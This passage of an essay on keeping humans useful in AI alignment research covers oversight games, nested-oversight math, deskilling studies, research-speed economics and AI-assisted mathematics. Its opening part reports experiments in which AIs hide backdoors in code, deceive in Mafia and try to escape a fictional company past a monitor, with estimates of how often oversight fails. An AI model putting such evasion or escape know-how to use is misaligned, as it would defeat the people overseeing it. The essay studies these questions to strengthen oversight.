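With equal ratings, each side wins half the time. If Houdini is 400 points ahead, the Guard wins one game in eleven.

To measure general ability, Engels and colleagues used ratings from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two models and choose the better one. A lead of 400 points there means that people should prefer the stronger model about ten times in eleven. The researchers then estimated how often oversight would succeed across a gap of that size:

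| Game | What happens | Success of oversight |
|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Five villagers try to find and vote out one secret enemy | 13.5% |
| Debate | Two AIs argue for opposite answers, and a weaker judge chooses | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | An AI hides a harmful function in a working program, and a reviewer looks for it | 10.0% |
| Wargames | An AI tries to escape from a fictional company while a monitor tries to stop it | 9.4% |

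Debate has a much higher estimate than the other three games, but at this gap the judge gained almost nothing from the debate, since a coin flip would be right half the time. The estimates for all four games fall further as the stronger AI improves.

The games differed in who benefited more from greater ability. In debates, more capable judges did better, but more capable debaters were no more likely to win. In Backdoor Code, ability helped the attacker more. More capable attackers were more likely to write a backdoor that worked, but they were no better at hiding a working one.

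These estimates already assume nested oversight, in which a trusted AI oversees a slightly stronger one, which then oversees the next, so that people don't have to supervise a much stronger AI directly. Bowkis and colleagues describe a chain of agents like this. Every step has to succeed, and making the steps smaller makes each one easier but requires more of them.

Whether nesting helps depends mainly on who has the advantage when both sides are equally able. Call the overseer's advantage A, in Elo points. Suppose the total gap in general ability is 800 points, n equal steps cover it, and each extra point of general ability adds one point of skill at the game. The chance that every step succeeds is then

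[1 / (1 + 10^((800/n − A)/400))]^n.

This gives the following results:

| Overseer's advantage at equal ability | Success with one step | Best number of steps | Success with that number |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 points | 1% | 1 | 1% |
| 200 points | 3% | 3 | 7% |
| 400 points | 9% | 4 | 33% |
| 800 points | 50% | 5 | 88% |

Extra steps don't help if neither side has an advantage, but if overseers have a large one, nesting can let them control AIs that would otherwise beat them half the time. Developers should therefore try to give overseers an advantage before adding more steps. For instance, they could let an overseer see the other AI's internal state, run copies of it in many invented situations, or spend far more time examining its work than the AI spent producing it.

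The percentages are weak evidence of how well people could oversee future AIs. All the players were AI models from 2025 or earlier, and they deceived each other because the researchers told them to. In Wargames, a third AI decided whether the escape had succeeded. Many of the backdoors would have been obvious to a human programmer. The formula for nested oversight also assumes that the steps are independent, so it leaves out the shared errors that worry Bowkis and colleagues. The study's more useful result is that the same gap in ability can matter a great deal or very little, depending on the overseer's task.

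In practice, people usually review one AI's answer instead of judging a debate. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) notes that judges do worse in this arrangement when the AI argues for a wrong answer half the time. Human judges often went wrong because the AI had obscured the relevant evidence. The proposed remedy is to ignore how persuasive the AI is and accept a claim only if it passes a series of checks, each with a known maximum rate of passing false claims. If that maximum is one in five and the checks are independent, a false claim has at most a 1 in 3,125 chance of passing five of them. Checks that tend to miss the same errors would give much less protection. The method could let people accept results they don't understand, but only if someone can find suitable checks. That is easy for arithmetic and may be impossible for a claim about what a superintelligence would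 do.

### Whether people keep the ability to judge

Researchers learn to judge experiments largely by running their own. If AIs run all the experiments, experienced people may lose this skill and newcomers may never acquire it. Humans could then stop being useful sooner, because their judgement would decline while AI improved. They would also be less prepared to resume making decisions if AIs ever handed them back.

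The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Zhou, 2025) reviews a study of four Polish centres that began using AI to highlight possible growths on the screen. The researchers looked only at examinations done without AI. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4 per cent of these examinations in the three months before the centres introduced AI, and in 22.4 per cent in the three months afterwards. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

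The study can't establish that AI caused the whole decline. Zhou points out that the patients before and after differed, and that it isn't clear why they were examined without AI. The researchers adjusted for several differences and still found a decline, but they didn't report how long doctors spent looking, which strongly affects what doctors find. The number of advanced adenomas found per examination hardly changed.

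Later studies are more reassuring. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 examinations before they had AI, while they used it, and after they lost it. The experienced doctors found a polyp of at least five millimetres in 28.3 per cent of examinations before having AI and 27.2 per cent after losing it, a difference that chance could easily explain. The results are consistent with a small loss of skill, but probably not with one as large as the Polish study suggested.

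A Japanese study followed 53 doctors for three years. According to the *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026), those who were already good at finding adenomas kept improving at examinations done without AI, and the others stayed about the same. Sánchez treats the Polish result as a warning sign that needs further testing, which seems right given these later findings.

Experiments on learning have found clearer effects. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) asked people to solve fraction problems and let some of them use an AI, then removed it without warning. In the larger of two fraction experiments, people who had used the AI solved 71 per cent of the remaining problems, compared with 77 per cent for those who had worked alone. Most of the harm was among people who said they had asked the AI for answers.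 They solved 65 per cent, while those who had asked for hints or explanations solved 76 per cent. People chose how to use the AI, so part of this difference may be due to existing differences between the two groups.

Professional programmers show a similar pattern. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* describes a 2026 experiment by Shen and Tamkin in which software engineers learned to use unfamiliar programming tools. Those with AI help scored 17 per cent lower on a later quiz and weren't significantly faster. Engineers who stayed engaged with the problem tended to learn more than those who delegated it.

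People may not notice this happening. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (Wu, Belem and Fu, 2026) found that people's scores on logic puzzles with AI help overestimated how well they would do without it. A laboratory that judged its researchers by the work they produce with AI could overestimate their unaided ability in the same way.

None of these studies measured whether people can still evaluate research after years of delegating it. Spotting a growth on a screen is a narrow visual skill, and the doctors still carried out every examination themselves. Alignment researchers might stop designing experiments altogether, so they could lose more. But a 15-minute session with fractions can't show what happens to experts who care about their work and have years of practice. The results apply most directly to newcomers, who have yet to learn the skills. They also suggest an easy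 precaution, which is for researchers to predict the result of an experiment, or write down the main objections to it, before reading the AI's analysis.

Bodkin and colleagues propose requiring laboratories to test whether their staff still understand the work. Independent auditors would choose a piece of research, such as a change to how a model is trained, and question the people responsible for it. The questioning would resemble a doctoral oral examination, and nobody could use AI during it. Between them, the staff would need to understand thoroughly how the work was designed and carried out, and what the code does. If they failed, they would have to stop work on that project until they understood it. Repeated failures would stop the team from releasing anything.

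This would slow research, and a laboratory with less careful rivals might not accept the delay. It would also prevent AIs from contributing anything that their human colleagues couldn't learn to explain, which might rule out some of the best alignment research. The audits would exempt the underlying causes of a model's behavior, because nobody in the industry understands those well, so staff could pass without being able to explain why their model behaves safely.

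## What slower human partners add to faster AI researchers

Even people who can still catch some of the AIs' mistakes may not be worth waiting for. If an AI works 30 times as fast as a person, it does a month of human work in a day.

### Labour and bottlenecks

Suppose a laboratory has 100 human alignment researchers and 1,000 AIs that are just as good but work 30 times as fast, roughly the speed Redwood Research suggests for the first AIs to take over safety work. In a month, the humans do 100 researcher-months of work and the AIs do 30,000. Adding four more AIs would more than make up for losing all the humans. If humans only add more of the same labour, their contribution becomes negligible long before superintelligence.

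People have a much larger effect, for better or worse, if some of the work has to wait for them. Computer engineers use a formula called Amdahl's law for programs in which only some parts can run faster. If people do a share h of the work at normal speed and AIs do the rest s times faster, the whole project speeds up by a factor of

1 / (h + (1 − h)/s).

If AIs work 30 times as fast as people, they can finish a project that would take people 100 months in about 3.3 months. If people must do 5 per cent of the work, their part takes 5 months and the AIs' part takes about 3.2. The project then takes 8.2 months, which is still about 12 times as fast as people working alone. Keeping people involved makes the project take about 2.5 times as long as it would with AIs alone, so it is worthwhile only if the gain in quality or safety outweighs the delay.

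| Share of the work that people do | Times slower than AIs alone, if AIs work at 30 times human speed | Times slower, if AIs work at 300 times human speed |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.3 | 4 |
| 5% | 2.5 | 16 |
| 20% | 6.8 | 61 |

As AIs get faster, leaving the same share of the work to humans slows research more, relative to what the AIs could do alone. A laboratory that wants to keep people involved would have to keep reducing their share and save them for the few decisions where they help most.

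The harm from a delay depends on how close rivals are. Suppose AIs working alone have a 10 per cent chance of making a disastrous mistake, and people would catch half of such mistakes. Involving people then raises the chance of success by about five percentage points. If each month of delay adds one point to the chance that a reckless rival gets ahead, the extra 4.8 months cancel almost all of this gain. If no rival is within a year of the laboratory, involving people is well worth the delay.

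Human review delays the AIs much less if they keep working during it. Suppose each review takes two weeks, one result in ten is wrong, and the AIs throw away whatever they built on a wrong result. They then lose an average of 0.2 weeks per review, instead of the two weeks they would lose by waiting. This doesn't work for steps that nobody can undo, such as giving a new model control of its own security.

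The AIs may also have to wait for things other than human work. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) treats human labour, data and computing power for experiments as among the inputs that could hold AI research back. Suppose 10 per cent of the 100-month project is training runs that nobody can speed up. AIs alone would then make the project only 7.7 times as fast. If people can do their 5 per cent during the training runs, they add no delay.

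### The economics of work after AGI

Economists have asked whether any work would still have to wait for people after AGI. In *We Won't be Missed*, Restrepo (2025) assumes that AI can eventually do every kind of work with a finite amount of computing power, and that computing power keeps growing. Restrepo calls work a bottleneck if the economy can't keep growing unless people or computers do more of it, or it becomes ever more valuable. Bottlenecks might include science, decision-making and energy production. Other work is supplementary, meaning the economy can grow without more of it. Supplementary work might include crafts, hospitality and academic economics.

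Restrepo proves that AIs eventually take on all the bottleneck work. If people kept one bottleneck task to themselves, AIs would do more and more of everything else while human output on that task stayed the same. Extra computing power would soon help more on the human task than anywhere else, so it would make sense to use some there. People might go on doing the task too, but other work would not have to wait for them.

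If every task is a bottleneck, total output approaches

Y = A × (Q + H),

where Q is the economy's computing power, H is the computing power needed to replace its human workers, and A is a constant that converts computing power into output. People and computers now simply add to each other's output, like the 100 people and 1,000 AIs in the laboratory. A worker earns the value of the computing power that he or she saves. Restrepo expects average wages to be higher than before AGI, but they stop rising as the economy grows, so labour's share of income falls towards zero. Restrepo cites estimates that a human brain performs up to 10¹⁸ operations a second and that the world's computers could one day perform 10⁵⁴. Eight billion brains would contribute at most 8 × 10²⁷.

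This implies that human bottlenecks in alignment research won't last forever, but it doesn't give a date. Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025), in *Discussion*, say the predictions apply to a world with AGI and abundant computing resources. A laboratory in its first year with AGI might be very short of chips, and people who helped it use fewer would still be useful.

*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) replies to Restrepo that the real limit on growth is the cost of human verification. If companies use more and more AI labour without enough human oversight, some of the output will be "counterfeit utility", which looks valuable but harms the economy. The paper concludes that humans "will indeed be missed", because they will be needed to direct AIs, verify their work and accept liability for it. Slop in alignment research is a good example of counterfeit utility, because it looks valuable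 until somebody relies on it.

Restrepo's assumption covers verification too, since an AI that can do every kind of work can also check it. That may eventually be true, but human checking could remain a bottleneck until people have good evidence that they can trust an AI's checks.

### Chess

Chess is the best-known case of people staying useful alongside machines that could beat them. In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue computer beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov. The next year, Kasparov played Veselin Topalov in León, Spain, in a match where both could consult a computer. Kasparov had beaten Topalov 4–0 without computers a month earlier, but this match ended 3–3. The computers seem to have made up for much of the difference between the two players.

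In 2005 an online "freestyle" chess tournament accepted any combination of people and computers. Two American amateurs, Steven Cramton and Zackary Stephen, won it with three ordinary computers, ahead of grandmasters who also had computers. Kasparov later credited their skill at directing their machines. Teams of people and computers still seemed to have an advantage at the Freestyle Battle of 2014, where they won 53 games and chess programs playing alone won 42.

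This is weak evidence. If teams and programs had been equally good, teams would have won at least 53 of the 95 games by chance about one time in seven. Entrants also chose their own equipment, so some teams may have won because they had faster computers or compared the suggestions of several programs, which doesn't require a person. None of these tournaments compared the same program with and without a human partner.

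It is even harder to say when the advantage ended. Chess programs kept improving after 2014. In correspondence chess, players are allowed to use them and can take days over a move, and almost all games between the best players are now draws. A person might still be improving some of the moves, but a draw wouldn't show it. Teams most likely had an advantage by 2005 and lost most of it during the 2010s. Programs began to beat the best players reliably around 2005, so people may have stayed useful for about ten years after that.

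Alignment researchers shouldn't count on ten years, because AIs that do research could help build their own successors, whereas people wrote and improved the chess programs of that period.

### Experiments with human and AI teams

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), a review in *Nature Human Behaviour*, covered a much wider range of tasks. It combined 370 results from 106 experiments. According to the abstract on The Living Library, a research website, the researchers registered their plan in advance and searched three databases for experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment had to report how well people and the AI each did alone and how well they did together.

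On average, human-AI teams did 0.23 standard deviations worse than the better of the two partners working alone (95 per cent confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39), but 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone. Adding an AI therefore usually helped a person, even though the team often did worse than the AI would have done alone.

Human-AI teams beat people working alone by 0.46 standard deviations when the people were better than the AI, but did worse than the AI alone by 0.54 when the AI was better. In one experiment, people identified birds in pictures with 81 per cent accuracy and the AI with 73 per cent, but together they reached 90 per cent. In another, people spotted fake hotel reviews with 55 per cent accuracy and the AI with 73 per cent, and together they reached 69 per cent. Someone who is good at a task can probably also tell when to ignore the AI, while someone who is bad at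 it will sometimes ignore good advice.

MIT Sloan, the business school where all three researchers work, adds that human-AI teams did better at creating content than at making decisions. Partners can divide up the many small jobs in writing a report, but in a typical decision task both answer the same question and the person chooses between the answers. This finding is less certain because only about one in ten results came from creative tasks.

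The overall average probably slightly understates how well teams do, because it compares each team with the better of two noisy scores. The experiments also predate today's AI agents. But the medical trial in which GPT-4 did much better alone than with doctors fits the same pattern.

People now divide work with AI differently from most participants in those experiments. In a study of sessions with its coding agent, Claude Code, Anthropic found that people made about 70 per cent of the decisions about what to do and 20 per cent of those about how to do it. This division looks more like the one in the creative tasks, where teams did better. But people may make most of the plans simply because they are the ones who want the software, so the study doesn't show that they are better planners.

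### Mathematics in 2026

When Levent Alpöge and Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, Alpöge's help seems to have mattered most early on. As a student, Alpöge secretly planned to work on the problem decades later and tried to learn every tool it might require, according to a statement quoted in *Re* (Borretti, 2026). In an account reprinted in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Alpöge describes trying to combine two ideas that worked in a toy setting, and guiding Claude to the corresponding situation in the full problem. Claude then took dozens of steps that amazed Alpöge, who wrote that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line".

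On this account, Alpöge supplied research taste by recognising which simple case was worth copying. Marcus quotes the AI researcher Christian Szegedy, who said Alpöge had "made all the right (life) choices at the right time". In *Initial Thoughts on RH*, the mathematician who writes as Persiflage (2026) thinks Alpöge may be better than anyone else at getting new theorems out of AI, but doesn't know how much of this comes from skill and how much from access to better models and more computing power.

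An earlier attempt provides a rough comparison. People at Anthropic asked Claude to prove the hypothesis and gave it little more than encouragement. It failed, but Anthropic reports that Claude found a new result about the zeta function, which is central to the problem, and mathematicians then examined that result. Claude has improved quickly, so the later success could be due to a better model, Alpöge's guidance or both. A fair test would give the same model the same computing power but no mathematician.

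Claude needed much less guidance with Fermat's Last Theorem, because mathematicians had already proved it in 1995. The task was to rewrite their proof in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. In August 2026, dozens of copies of Claude did this in 11 days under one researcher, Tianyi Peng. They wrote 13 million lines of code and proved about 29,500 intermediate theorems. According to Anthropic, Peng's only mathematical input was occasional instructions such as "Jacobian as a scheme sounds high priority". Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean* adds that people wrote no mathematics beyond the one line stating the theorem.

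People helped more by changing how the AIs worked together. Early attempts failed because the AIs lost track of the project and stopped collaborating effectively. The AIs succeeded after moving to Prove2Me, a platform designed by Peng's group at Columbia University. Prove2Me kept a shared map of which statements depended on which, so each AI could see what to prove next.

By November the AIs could repeat the proof without Peng or Prove2Me. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) describes how 1,000 of them did it in 28.7 hours, about nine times as fast as before, with a proof one-seventh as long. They shared a database, and one AI assigned work to the other 999. The only messages during the run were 19 automatic reminders telling the lead AI how much time was left.

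The faster run doesn't prove that Peng had been slowing the AIs down, because it used many more AIs and a newer model. The AIs also started with 47 proved results from the first run and a list of 60 statements that broke the problem into milestones, which is much of what a human planner would have provided. But stopping even once to wait a day for a researcher's answer would have made the run take almost twice as long.

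The mathematician Kevin Buzzard had £1 million and five years to work on a Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. He ran the computer checks on Anthropic's proof of the same theorem himself, and it passed. In his blog post Xena's *FLT* (2026), he explains that he still has work to do. He is adding basic concepts from modern number theory to Lean's library and has promised a document that will let people explore the modern proof, which differs from the one Claude followed.

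The Riemann proof has also taken longer to understand than to check. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that four computer checks had finished without errors by the day after the proof's release. A guide for human readers, which Rubinstein is writing with help from several AIs, had reached 265 pages a day later but still relied on 13 statements that it didn't prove. Mathematicians can take their time because they already know the theorem is true. In alignment, people might need to understand why a method works before they use it, because that could be their best way of predicting where it will fail.

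### When there is no clear test of success

Every game of chess has a result, and Lean accepts or rejects a proof. Alpöge could let Claude pursue mathematics he hadn't foreseen without having to trust it, because Lean would have rejected the proof if any step had been wrong. Many claims about alignment have no such test, so a researcher who falls behind the AI can't safely let it continue in the same way.

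A clear test also helps people learn when to defer to a machine. A chess player who overrules a computer and loses can study the game and do better next time. But an alignment team might overrule its AIs about what an honesty test implies and never find out who was right. It could keep interfering long after its judgement had become worse than theirs, as Kokotajlo expects powerful people to do, or defer too early because the AIs were always more persuasive.

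However, the lack of a test could also keep people useful for longer, because AIs may take longest to overtake the best humans at work that nobody can score. If people are still better at conceptual alignment research, the experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues reviewed suggest that people and AIs working together could do better than either alone.

People can also be useful because they make different mistakes than AIs do. The AIs that do alignment research and the AIs that review it may have the same blind spots. Suppose the research contains 100 serious mistakes and AI reviewers find 90. Another group of the same AIs might find none of the remaining ten. People who could find only 30 of the original 100 would find about three of those ten, as long as the mistakes they miss are independent of the ones the AIs miss.

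This works only if people add their own objections to the AIs' and can't dismiss the AIs' objections too easily. If they wrongly dismissed even four of the 90 mistakes the AIs found, they would do more harm than good. Something similar probably happened in the experiments where people made the final decision and did worse than the AI alone.

An AI from another company might provide some of the same independence as human partners, without the wait. But companies train their models on much of the same text and in similar ways, so their AIs may share more blind spots than people expect. A laboratory could test this by planting mistakes, as Carlsmith suggests for testing debate, and comparing which ones its own AIs, another company's AIs and its human researchers miss.
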